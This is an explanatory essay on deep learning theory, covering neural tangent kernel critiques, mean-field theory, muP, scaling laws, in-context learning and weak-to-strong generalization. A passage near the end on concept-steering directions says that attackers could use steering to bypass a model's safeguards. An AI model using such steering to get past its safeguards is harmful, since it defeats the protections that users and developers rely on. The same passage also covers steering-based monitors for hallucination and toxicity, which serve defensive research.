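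Under the kernel approximation, second-order optimizers, which use curvature as well as slope, should converge quickly on wide networks because the problem is nearly linear. The guarantee of fast convergence requires that the network's derivatives change by less than a set amount near the starting point. On a toy problem with 16 examples, a two-layer network violated this condition at widths of up to ten million neurons. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, the measured change was many orders of magnitude too large. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the optimizers might still converge quickly on these networks.

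The test on uncertainty is more damaging. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses an action and sees the reward, and must balance exploring uncertain actions against repeating good ones. Kernel theory gives a formula for how much to explore. On standard benchmarks, the formula made networks explore almost all the time, and they often did no better than choosing at random. A well-chosen constant worked best. The paper that proposed the formula had also used a constant in its experiments.

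Wenger and colleagues also tested the idea that wide networks forget old tasks less when they learn new ones, because their weights hardly change. This held for a shallow network, but in residual networks it held only when training on each task stopped early. With full training, the residual networks' weights changed a lot even at widths beyond those in practical use, and forgetting did not decrease with width.

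More recent results are mostly similar. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) found that adding a layer to a network changed the prediction error differently from adding one to its kernel. A kernel that does not account for training also predicted almost as well as the NTK, which is a problem for a theory meant to describe training. In *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, which they call a preliminary study, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks with 2 to 32 layers to distinguish airplanes from frogs. The kernel generally changed more during training as depth grew relative to width, even with an initialization that made the starting kernel almost the same in every run. A kernel that is consistent across runs at the start can therefore still change during training.

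The proofs also remain far from practice. One lazy-regime theorem in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) requires between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ neurons even for small examples. However, in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud (2025) disputes the standard objections that hidden activations cannot vary in very wide networks and that the kernel's solution no longer depends on the data in very deep ones.

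These experiments are strong evidence that the tangent kernel at initialization is a poor model of ordinary image classifiers. They cannot show that every simplified model fails, and Wenger and colleagues say they did not test other infinite-width theories.

### Where linear models do well

Linearized models still reproduce some of the surprising phenomena seen in deep learning. Simon and colleagues list double descent (the peak and fall in test error that Belkin and colleagues found) and power-law learning curves. Theorists can also accurately predict the test error of kernel regression from the structure of the data. But Vyas and colleagues' exponents show that the kernel's power-law curve has the wrong slope, so the kernel can explain why error falls as a power law but not how little data a network needs.

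The best evidence for linearity in large models comes from fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained language model a little more for a particular task. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear, and *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) also cites empirical support for the linear approximation in pretrained language models. This is plausible because the model already has useful features, so small changes to its weights may be enough to adapt it to the task.

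It does not always hold. In 2023, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning with prompts can behave like a kernel method under certain conditions, and found that meaningful prompts were critical. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that Malladi's own results include cases where fine-tuning was not linear. Their response was to enforce linearity with a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights θ₀:

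minimize (error on the new task) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

Without the penalty, their bound on how far the weights can move grows in proportion to the training time t. With it, t is replaced by (1 − e^−λt)/λ, which never exceeds 1/λ. If λ = 0.1, the bound never exceeds its unpenalized value at t = 10, however long training lasts. But the bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of its linear approximation still grows with time. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also warn that too large a λ can hurt performance.

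These results do not show that a kernel explains how the model learned in the first place, because near-linear fine-tuning uses features that pretraining had already produced. This is consistent with what Vyas and colleagues saw in image classifiers, where a kernel worked well once training had shaped it.

### An infinite network that learns features

Mean-field theory, in which a network's features change during training, answers the complaint that infinitely wide networks learn no features. Montanari, Song Mei and Phan-Minh Nguyen published one of the first versions in 2018, two years before the award. Other groups developed it at about the same time, including Chizat and Bach, who were also among the first critics of lazy training.

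The difference is in how one scales the output. Take a two-layer network with N neurons,

f(x) = s × Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x)

where σ is the neuron's nonlinear function and s is a scale that depends on N. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each starts by contributing about +1 or −1 at random. Most of the contributions cancel, and the sum has a typical size of √10,000 = 100.

- With s = 1/√N, the output starts at about 1. To change it by 1, training has to change the sum by 100, which is only 0.01 per neuron. As N grows, this shrinks to zero and the features freeze. This is the NTK limit.
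- With s = 1/N, the output starts at about 0.01. To change it by 1, training has to change the sum by 10,000, or 1 per neuron, as much as each neuron contributed at the start. This stays the same however large N becomes, so the features change.

Because there are so many neurons, mean-field theory describes the distribution of their parameters rather than following each neuron. This distribution evolves during training according to a differential equation. The mean-field description is harder to work with than the NTK limit.

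Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on a synthetic task in 100 dimensions, with labels generated by a three-neuron network. As they widened the trained network, its test error rose under the 1/√N scaling but stayed close to zero under 1/N. The higher error therefore comes from the 1/√N scaling, which freezes the features, and an infinite-width theory can avoid that scaling.

It is less clear whether mean-field theory also describes practical networks. Vyas and colleagues argue that these networks usually do not start from the small scale the theory assumes, and that they learn features because their width is finite. Simon and colleagues favor the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. On this view, finite size saves computation but typically worsens performance. They acknowledge that nobody has proved the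 hypothesis or even made it precise, and say that a general benefit of finite size, unobtainable by other means, would refute it. The drop in accuracy that Vyas and colleagues saw in very wide networks does not refute it, because a different scaling might have prevented the drop.

### A kernel that learns features

Belkin responded by changing the kernel. In *Science* in 2024, he, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and others described the recursive feature machine, which uses each round of kernel regression to update a matrix M for the next round. M sets how much each input direction counts in the distance between two examples.

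1. Start with M as the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally.
2. Fit an ordinary kernel predictor f to the training data. The similarity of two examples falls off exponentially with their distance, √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)).
3. At each training example, compute the gradient ∇f, which lists how quickly the prediction changes with each input. Replace M with the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the examples.
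4. Return to step 2 with the new M, and repeat for a few rounds.

Suppose there are two inputs, and after the first round the prediction has an average squared slope of 9 along x₁ and 0.01 along x₂, with no interaction between them. In the second round, a difference of 1 in x₁ counts as a distance of 3, and a difference of 1 in x₂ counts as 0.1. The second round can therefore follow changes in x₁ closely and largely ignore x₂, which a kernel that must treat all directions alike cannot do. But if the first fit has learned nothing about which inputs matter, its gradients are of little use to the next round.

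Belkin and his co-authors based the matrix in step 3 on trained networks. They observed that the first layer's weights W roughly satisfy WᵀW ∝ the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ, and that similar rules hold in deeper layers. Simon and colleagues describe the rule as heuristic and inexact but often strikingly accurate about the main directions, and say theorists can only partly explain it.

On a benchmark of 121 tabular datasets, the recursive feature machine had a higher average accuracy than neural networks and the other methods compared. This is a success, but deep networks are known mostly for their results on images and language.

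In each round, the method is a kernel method with fixed features, but its power comes from replacing those features between rounds. It therefore supports Belkin's defense of kernels as a good place to study deep learning, but also Barak's point that an explanation has to include how the features are learned.

### Carrying learning rates from small models to large ones

The clearest practical product of infinite-width theory came from outside the collaboration. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed the maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules for changing a network's initial weights and learning rates as it gets wider. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Engineers usually find a good one by trial and error, which is very expensive when each trial means training a large model.

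A rough calculation shows why the best learning rate depends on width. Each neuron in a hidden layer sums signals from every neuron in the previous layer. Common optimizers such as Adam move every weight by about the learning rate η at each step. If the weights all move in a helpful direction and the signals have size 1, the neuron's total input changes by about η × width. With η = 0.001, that change is 0.256 at a width of 256 and 4.096 at a width of 4,096, and the larger change could easily destabilize training. Dividing η by 16 at the larger width brings the change back to 0.256.

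μP works out such factors for every layer. It writes the learning rate as η₀ × width^c, where theory fixes the exponent c and the engineer tunes only η₀. Simon and colleagues explain that Yang and Hu looked for scalings under which an infinitely wide network neither blows up nor stops learning. They found that all of them lead either to frozen features, as in the NTK limit, or to features that change. μP belongs to the second group and extends the mean-field idea to deep networks.

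An engineer can therefore tune η₀ on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Yang and colleagues tested this by training transformers, the type of network behind language models, on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell with width under the standard rules but stayed nearly constant under μP. The theory does not fully explain why this works so well, because it describes the limit of infinite width, and the widths of practical models are much smaller than the sizes of their datasets. The method therefore also depends on the best settings stabilizing quickly as width increases. Simon and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that they do, because a few statistics that largely determine the best settings stabilize early.

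The LessWrong post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* partly retracts a skeptical review of Simon and colleagues' paper, and μP is one of the main reasons. The post says μP is widely regarded as perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory, and that it grew out of two-layer mean-field theory and work at Google Brain on how signals pass through untrained networks. Montanari can therefore take some credit for the ideas that led to μP, though the collaboration did not develop μP itself. The post also maintains that this work makes no progress on the puzzles raised by Zhang and by Nagarajan and Kolter. μP helps engineers train a large network well, but it does not explain why the trained network predicts well on new data.

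## Large language models: the critics and the members' answers

The collaboration's hypotheses were about networks that interpolate, meaning they go over the same training examples many times until they fit them all. Engineers train large language models differently. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Simon and colleagues describe modern systems as having hundreds of billions of parameters and learning from trillions of tokens. Kimi K2, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in 2025, has about one trillion parameters and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens in pretraining. A model that reads most of its text only once doesn't need to interpolate and has little opportunity to do so.

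Moonshot then trained K2 on examples of good answers and tool use. After that, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. The data and the objective change from stage to stage.

This means the collaboration's best-known results apply less directly to current practice. Benign overfitting concerns models that have fitted all the noise in their training data, which a pretrained language model usually hasn't done. Simon and colleagues add that a network with infinitely many parameters and a fixed dataset can interpolate perfectly, but this limit doesn't capture how the error of real models depends on their size. The older questions become relevant again when developers fine-tune on a small dataset for several passes, or run short of new text and reuse what they have.

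### How far behind is theory?

Zachary Lipton thought in 2023 that theory had not caught up even with the deep learning of 2014, at least not enough to guide practitioners reliably. In his interview with Goldblum and colleagues, he said that practice had since moved on to a "motley combination" of labeled data, human feedback and pretrained components. He expected this to be especially frustrating for theorists, because the data come from several populations and serve several objectives. But he thought a theory could be useful without explaining deep learning. For example, someone studying how to correct a predictor when the data shift can treat the network as a black box with a known error rate.

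Boaz Barak raises a more fundamental objection. In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, he argues that training a network is more like teaching a student a skill than fitting a statistical model, even though the code for the two looks just the same. Mixing data from two sources usually makes a statistical problem harder, but a student who practices algebra as well as calculus gets no worse at calculus. Pretraining is closer to the student's case, since more diverse data generally help. What a model learns is also useful for tasks it wasn't trained on, and new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow. Barak suspects that no complete theory of deep learning exists and that different aspects need different theories. His objection concerns statistics as textbooks present it, and he acknowledges that many statisticians have moved beyond that.

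The analogy fits what people do with language models better than it fits the pretraining error. That error falls smoothly as data increases, with diminishing returns, which Barak lists as a mark of statistical fitting. One published exponent for language models is 0.28, which means that halving the part of the error that depends on data requires about 12 times as much data.

Preetum Nakkiran takes a middle position in the same set of interviews as Lipton. He thinks researchers have made progress, though it has been less formal, quantitative and provable than he had hoped. Practitioners can often predict what a design change will do, which would be impossible if they understood nothing. He compares this understanding to the theory of evolution and the germ theory of disease, which also lack proofs, and warns that demanding full rigor would rule out studying many real phenomena.

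In April 2026 LawrenceC, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, responded more harshly to Simon and colleagues. LawrenceC's *Quick Paper Review* argues that their programme has mostly explained phenomena that were already known. The engineers LawrenceC had talked to did not find it useful for language models. The review also calls the programme far less ambitious than attempts to reverse-engineer trained networks, because it does not try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned. In a comment on another post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, LawrenceC wrote that the newer work had "dropped the level of ambition so much as to be uninteresting", but still called for much more research on theory.

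Three days after the review, LawrenceC partly retracted it in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The post explained that much of the pessimism came from seeing no coherent tradition with concrete successes, but that mean-field theory and μP turned out to belong to one. LawrenceC still thinks the field is far from an established theory of why particular architectures work or which features a network learns.

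None of these criticisms is aimed at the collaboration in particular, and its members did not write the next three papers as replies to these critics. Still, the papers show how stylized models might be useful. Each takes one behavior of language models and looks for a much simpler system that shares it.

### Learning a rule from the prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) studied it in a network with a single layer of attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input. They also made the layer linear by removing the step that normally turns attention scores into weights adding up to 1.

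Each training prompt contains N pairs (x, y) that follow a linear rule y = w·x, and then a new x whose y the network must predict. The rule w changes from prompt to prompt, so the network can't memorize it. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that, from a suitable random start and with an unlimited supply of prompts, gradient descent with infinitely small steps finds the best possible parameters, even though the problem is nonconvex. The trained network then predicts

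ŷ = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ × (average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples in the prompt)

where Γ is a matrix fixed during training. If the training prompts were long, Γ is close to the covariance of the inputs, and the formula gives nearly the best linear prediction.

Suppose there is one input with variance 1, so Γ is about 1, and the prompt contains the examples (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The average of yx is 3, so for x = 2 the network outputs 6, which is correct for the rule y = 3x.

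If the inputs double but the rule stays the same, the examples become (2, 6) and (−2, −6), the average becomes 12, and the network outputs 24. Ordinary least squares would give the right answer because it uses the spread of the inputs in the prompt, whereas this network relies on the spread in its training data. Training on prompts with varying spreads doesn't fix the single-layer network. Larger nonlinear transformers did better in experiments, so this weakness comes at least partly from the simplification.

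The extra error also depends on N, the length of the training prompts. With M examples in the test prompt, the extra error is at most of order 1/M + 1/N², so a longer test prompt cannot remove all of it. In the one-input example, N = 20 makes Γ equal to 1.1, and the network's answers stay about 9% too small however many examples the test prompt contains.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that results of this kind carry over to real language models. They mainly criticize three other papers that liken in-context learning to gradient descent, two of which constructed suitable transformer weights by hand. Real models learn to predict natural text, and in-context learning emerges as a by-product, whereas the networks in the theoretical work train on exactly the kind of task they later face. In LLaMA-7B, an open language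 model, the hand-built weights would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices to be zero, but the real matrices are far less sparse.

They also tested the order of the examples. Full gradient descent averages over all examples, so order makes no difference, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed noticeably when they shuffled eight examples in the prompt. Variants of gradient descent that process examples one at a time were less sensitive to order than the language model. Fine-tuning the model on the same examples changed its output differently from putting them in the prompt, and usually gave lower accuracy. On a news classification task, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%.

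Some of this criticism applies to Zhang, Frei and Bartlett. Their formula also averages over the examples and so ignores their order, and their network trains directly on regression prompts. The complaint about hand-built weights does not apply, since they proved that training finds the solution. Shen and colleagues accept that the equivalence they tested, which covers every task and every pretrained model, may be too strong a claim. They also could not check every part of the network where a hidden learning algorithm might operate. A real model might still do something like regression on some prompts, but the theorem gives little reason to think that such a model learns from ordinary text this way.

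### A scaling law without interpolation

Scaling laws are a better match for a linear model. A scaling law typically describes a language model's error as a constant plus one term that shrinks with the number of parameters M and another that shrinks with the amount of data N. This is puzzling because the standard statistical formula also has a variance term that grows with M, which implies that bigger models should eventually get worse.

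Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, with Bartlett as a co-author and funding from the collaboration, looked for the missing term. Their data have infinitely many input directions, with variances that fall as i^−a for some a > 1. The model sees only M random combinations of the inputs, has one parameter for each, and goes through N examples once. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its error above the noise is

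M^−(a−1) + N^−(a−1)/a

With a = 1.5, the exponents are 0.5 and 0.33, so halving the first term takes four times as many parameters and halving the second takes eight times as much data. Lin and colleagues simulated this case, and the scaling law they fitted to the results had exponents of 0.54 and 0.34.

The variance is still there, but the other terms mask it. In a single pass over N examples, gradient descent can learn only roughly N^(1/a) directions, however many parameters the model has. For a million examples and a = 1.5, that is 10,000 directions. Going from 100,000 parameters to a million therefore adds almost no variance, which stays at about 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01, the same order as the data term. This is implicit regularization in a model that never interpolates, which suggests that one half of the collaboration's second hypothesis can hold without the other.

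Lin and colleagues conjecture that language models follow clean scaling laws for the same reason, since they are usually underfitted after one or a few passes. They cite an experiment with up to seven passes in which the simple law broke down. A follow-up, *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025), shows that repeating data can also help when data are scarce and the task is hard enough. If the variances fall as i^−2 and the signal as i^−1.5, one pass gives a data exponent of 0.25, but enough passes raise it to 0.33. Halving the part of the error that depends on data then takes eight times as much data instead of 16.

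The model is linear, the proof assumes Gaussian data, and it is unclear whether the result holds for Adam, the type of optimizer that language model developers more often use. The value of a is also an assumption, and one can choose it to match some estimates from real models but not others. The best-known estimate for language models, by Hoffmann and others in 2022, has exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Setting a = 1.34 gives 0.34 and 0.25, which is fairly close. A 2024 reanalysis of the same work gave 0.35 and 0.37, which no value of a can produce because the formula always makes the data exponent smaller than the parameter exponent.

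Simon and colleagues say that a decisive test for any theory of scaling is whether it can predict these exponents from first principles. They concede that no framework can yet do so robustly across realistic settings. Most theorists think the exponents come largely from structure in the data, but the architecture and optimizer may matter too.

### A student that outperforms its teacher

In 2023, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model and found that it often outperformed the weaker model. They called this weak-to-strong generalization. It interests safety researchers because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

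Marko Medvedev, Nathan Srebro and others showed in 2025 that the effect doesn't require pretraining or a learner like GPT-4. Their teacher and student are both two-layer networks with a random, frozen first layer. The teacher has few neurons and learns the true task. The student has many more but learns only from the teacher's labels, and it outperforms the teacher if its training stops early.

A simplified calculation shows how stopping training early can keep a student from copying most of its teacher's mistakes. By time t, gradient descent has learned a fraction 1 − e^−λt of a pattern of strength λ. Suppose the true signal has strength 1 and the teacher's mistakes lie in patterns of strength 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99.3% of the signal but only 4.9% of the mistakes, so the squared error from those mistakes is about 0.24% of the teacher's. By t = 1,000, the student has copied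 nearly all of the mistakes.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) trains the student to convergence in the same model and finds that a limited number of features and training labels can produce the effect without early stopping.

The student can correct only mistakes that it is slow to learn. If the teacher gets the strong pattern wrong, the student will copy that mistake. Medvedev and colleagues also proved that, when the target has size 1, the student's error can't be much smaller than the square of the teacher's, so if the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's can be about 0.01 at best. They showed that a simple mechanism is enough for a student to outperform its teacher, but GPT-4 may have done so for another reason. It had already learned much in pretraining, and the weak labels may have mainly specified the task.

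### Members who study language models directly

Other members have worked on the language models themselves. In 2025, Bin Yu and colleagues introduced SPEX, a method that finds which parts of a prompt affect the output in combination. Suppose a model scores how positive a review is. Its score is 0 with both "not" and "good" hidden, 2 with only "good" visible, −1 with only "not" visible, and −2 with both visible. The words' separate effects add up to 1, but their combined effect is −2, so the interaction is −2 − 1 = −3.

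Testing every combination of words in a long prompt is impossible, since 1,000 words form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. SPEX assumes that only a few interactions matter and finds them with techniques from error-correcting codes. It handles inputs with about 1,000 parts, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. On long inputs, it reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on closed models. It identifies which words matter together but doesn't explain how the network combines them.

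Belkin, Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and Enric Boix-Adserà used recursive feature machines, a kernel method, to study how language models represent concepts internally. They recorded a model's internal activity on prompts that did and didn't involve a concept, and trained the kernel method to tell the two apart. The direction the method weights most heavily represents the concept. Adding that direction to the model's activity steers the output toward the concept, and a predictor built on such directions can monitor for it. In their tests, these predictors detected hallucinations and toxic content more accurately than language models that judged the text directly. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. Attackers could also use steering to bypass a model's safeguards.

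This is the best answer from a member to the charge that stylized models lead to nothing useful, because a method that grew out of research on kernels is now useful in large language models. But the method depends on directions that pretraining has already created, and it does not explain how pretraining creates them.

Belkin has also defended theory on safety grounds in a 2024 article, *The Necessity of Machine Learning Theory in Mitigating AI Risk*. The steering work supports the weaker claim that ideas from theory can help. Other researchers have found steering directions in simpler ways, such as subtracting the average activity on one set of prompts from that on another, so theory was not strictly necessary for this tool.

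### The wider defense of theory

Simon and colleagues, answering the sceptics on behalf of a broader group of theorists, concede that theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning. They respond to the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory by arguing that deep learning's success is recent and that theorists can now test ideas quickly by experiment.

They agree that today's solvable models are very primitive compared with language models, and expect closing the gap to take considerable time. In the meantime, they hope for "local theories" of individual parts, such as rules for setting learning rates or methods for tracing a model's behavior to its training data. This is a reasonable defense of the collaboration's approach too, although it means giving up, for now, on explaining a language model as a whole.

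Another objection is that low-level theory cannot explain a model's high-level behavior. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning needs a physics, a biology and a psychology, and that their work is the physics. Some critics would rather have a theory of data, but Simon and colleagues think the field needs a theory of learning as well. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argued that sophisticated theories of learning have struggled with the best language models because the complexity they miss is in the data. LawrenceC replied that nobody has shown a theory of data would be any more useful.

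The last objection is that AI will work out deep learning theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think AI is unlikely to suddenly solve it alone, and they expect human experts to stay involved. They add that theory is already useful. LawrenceC found this their weakest reply, largely because of doubts about how useful present theory is. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. Simon and colleagues also argue that, whoever does the research, people will need a theory they can understand unless they trust AI systems to police themselves.
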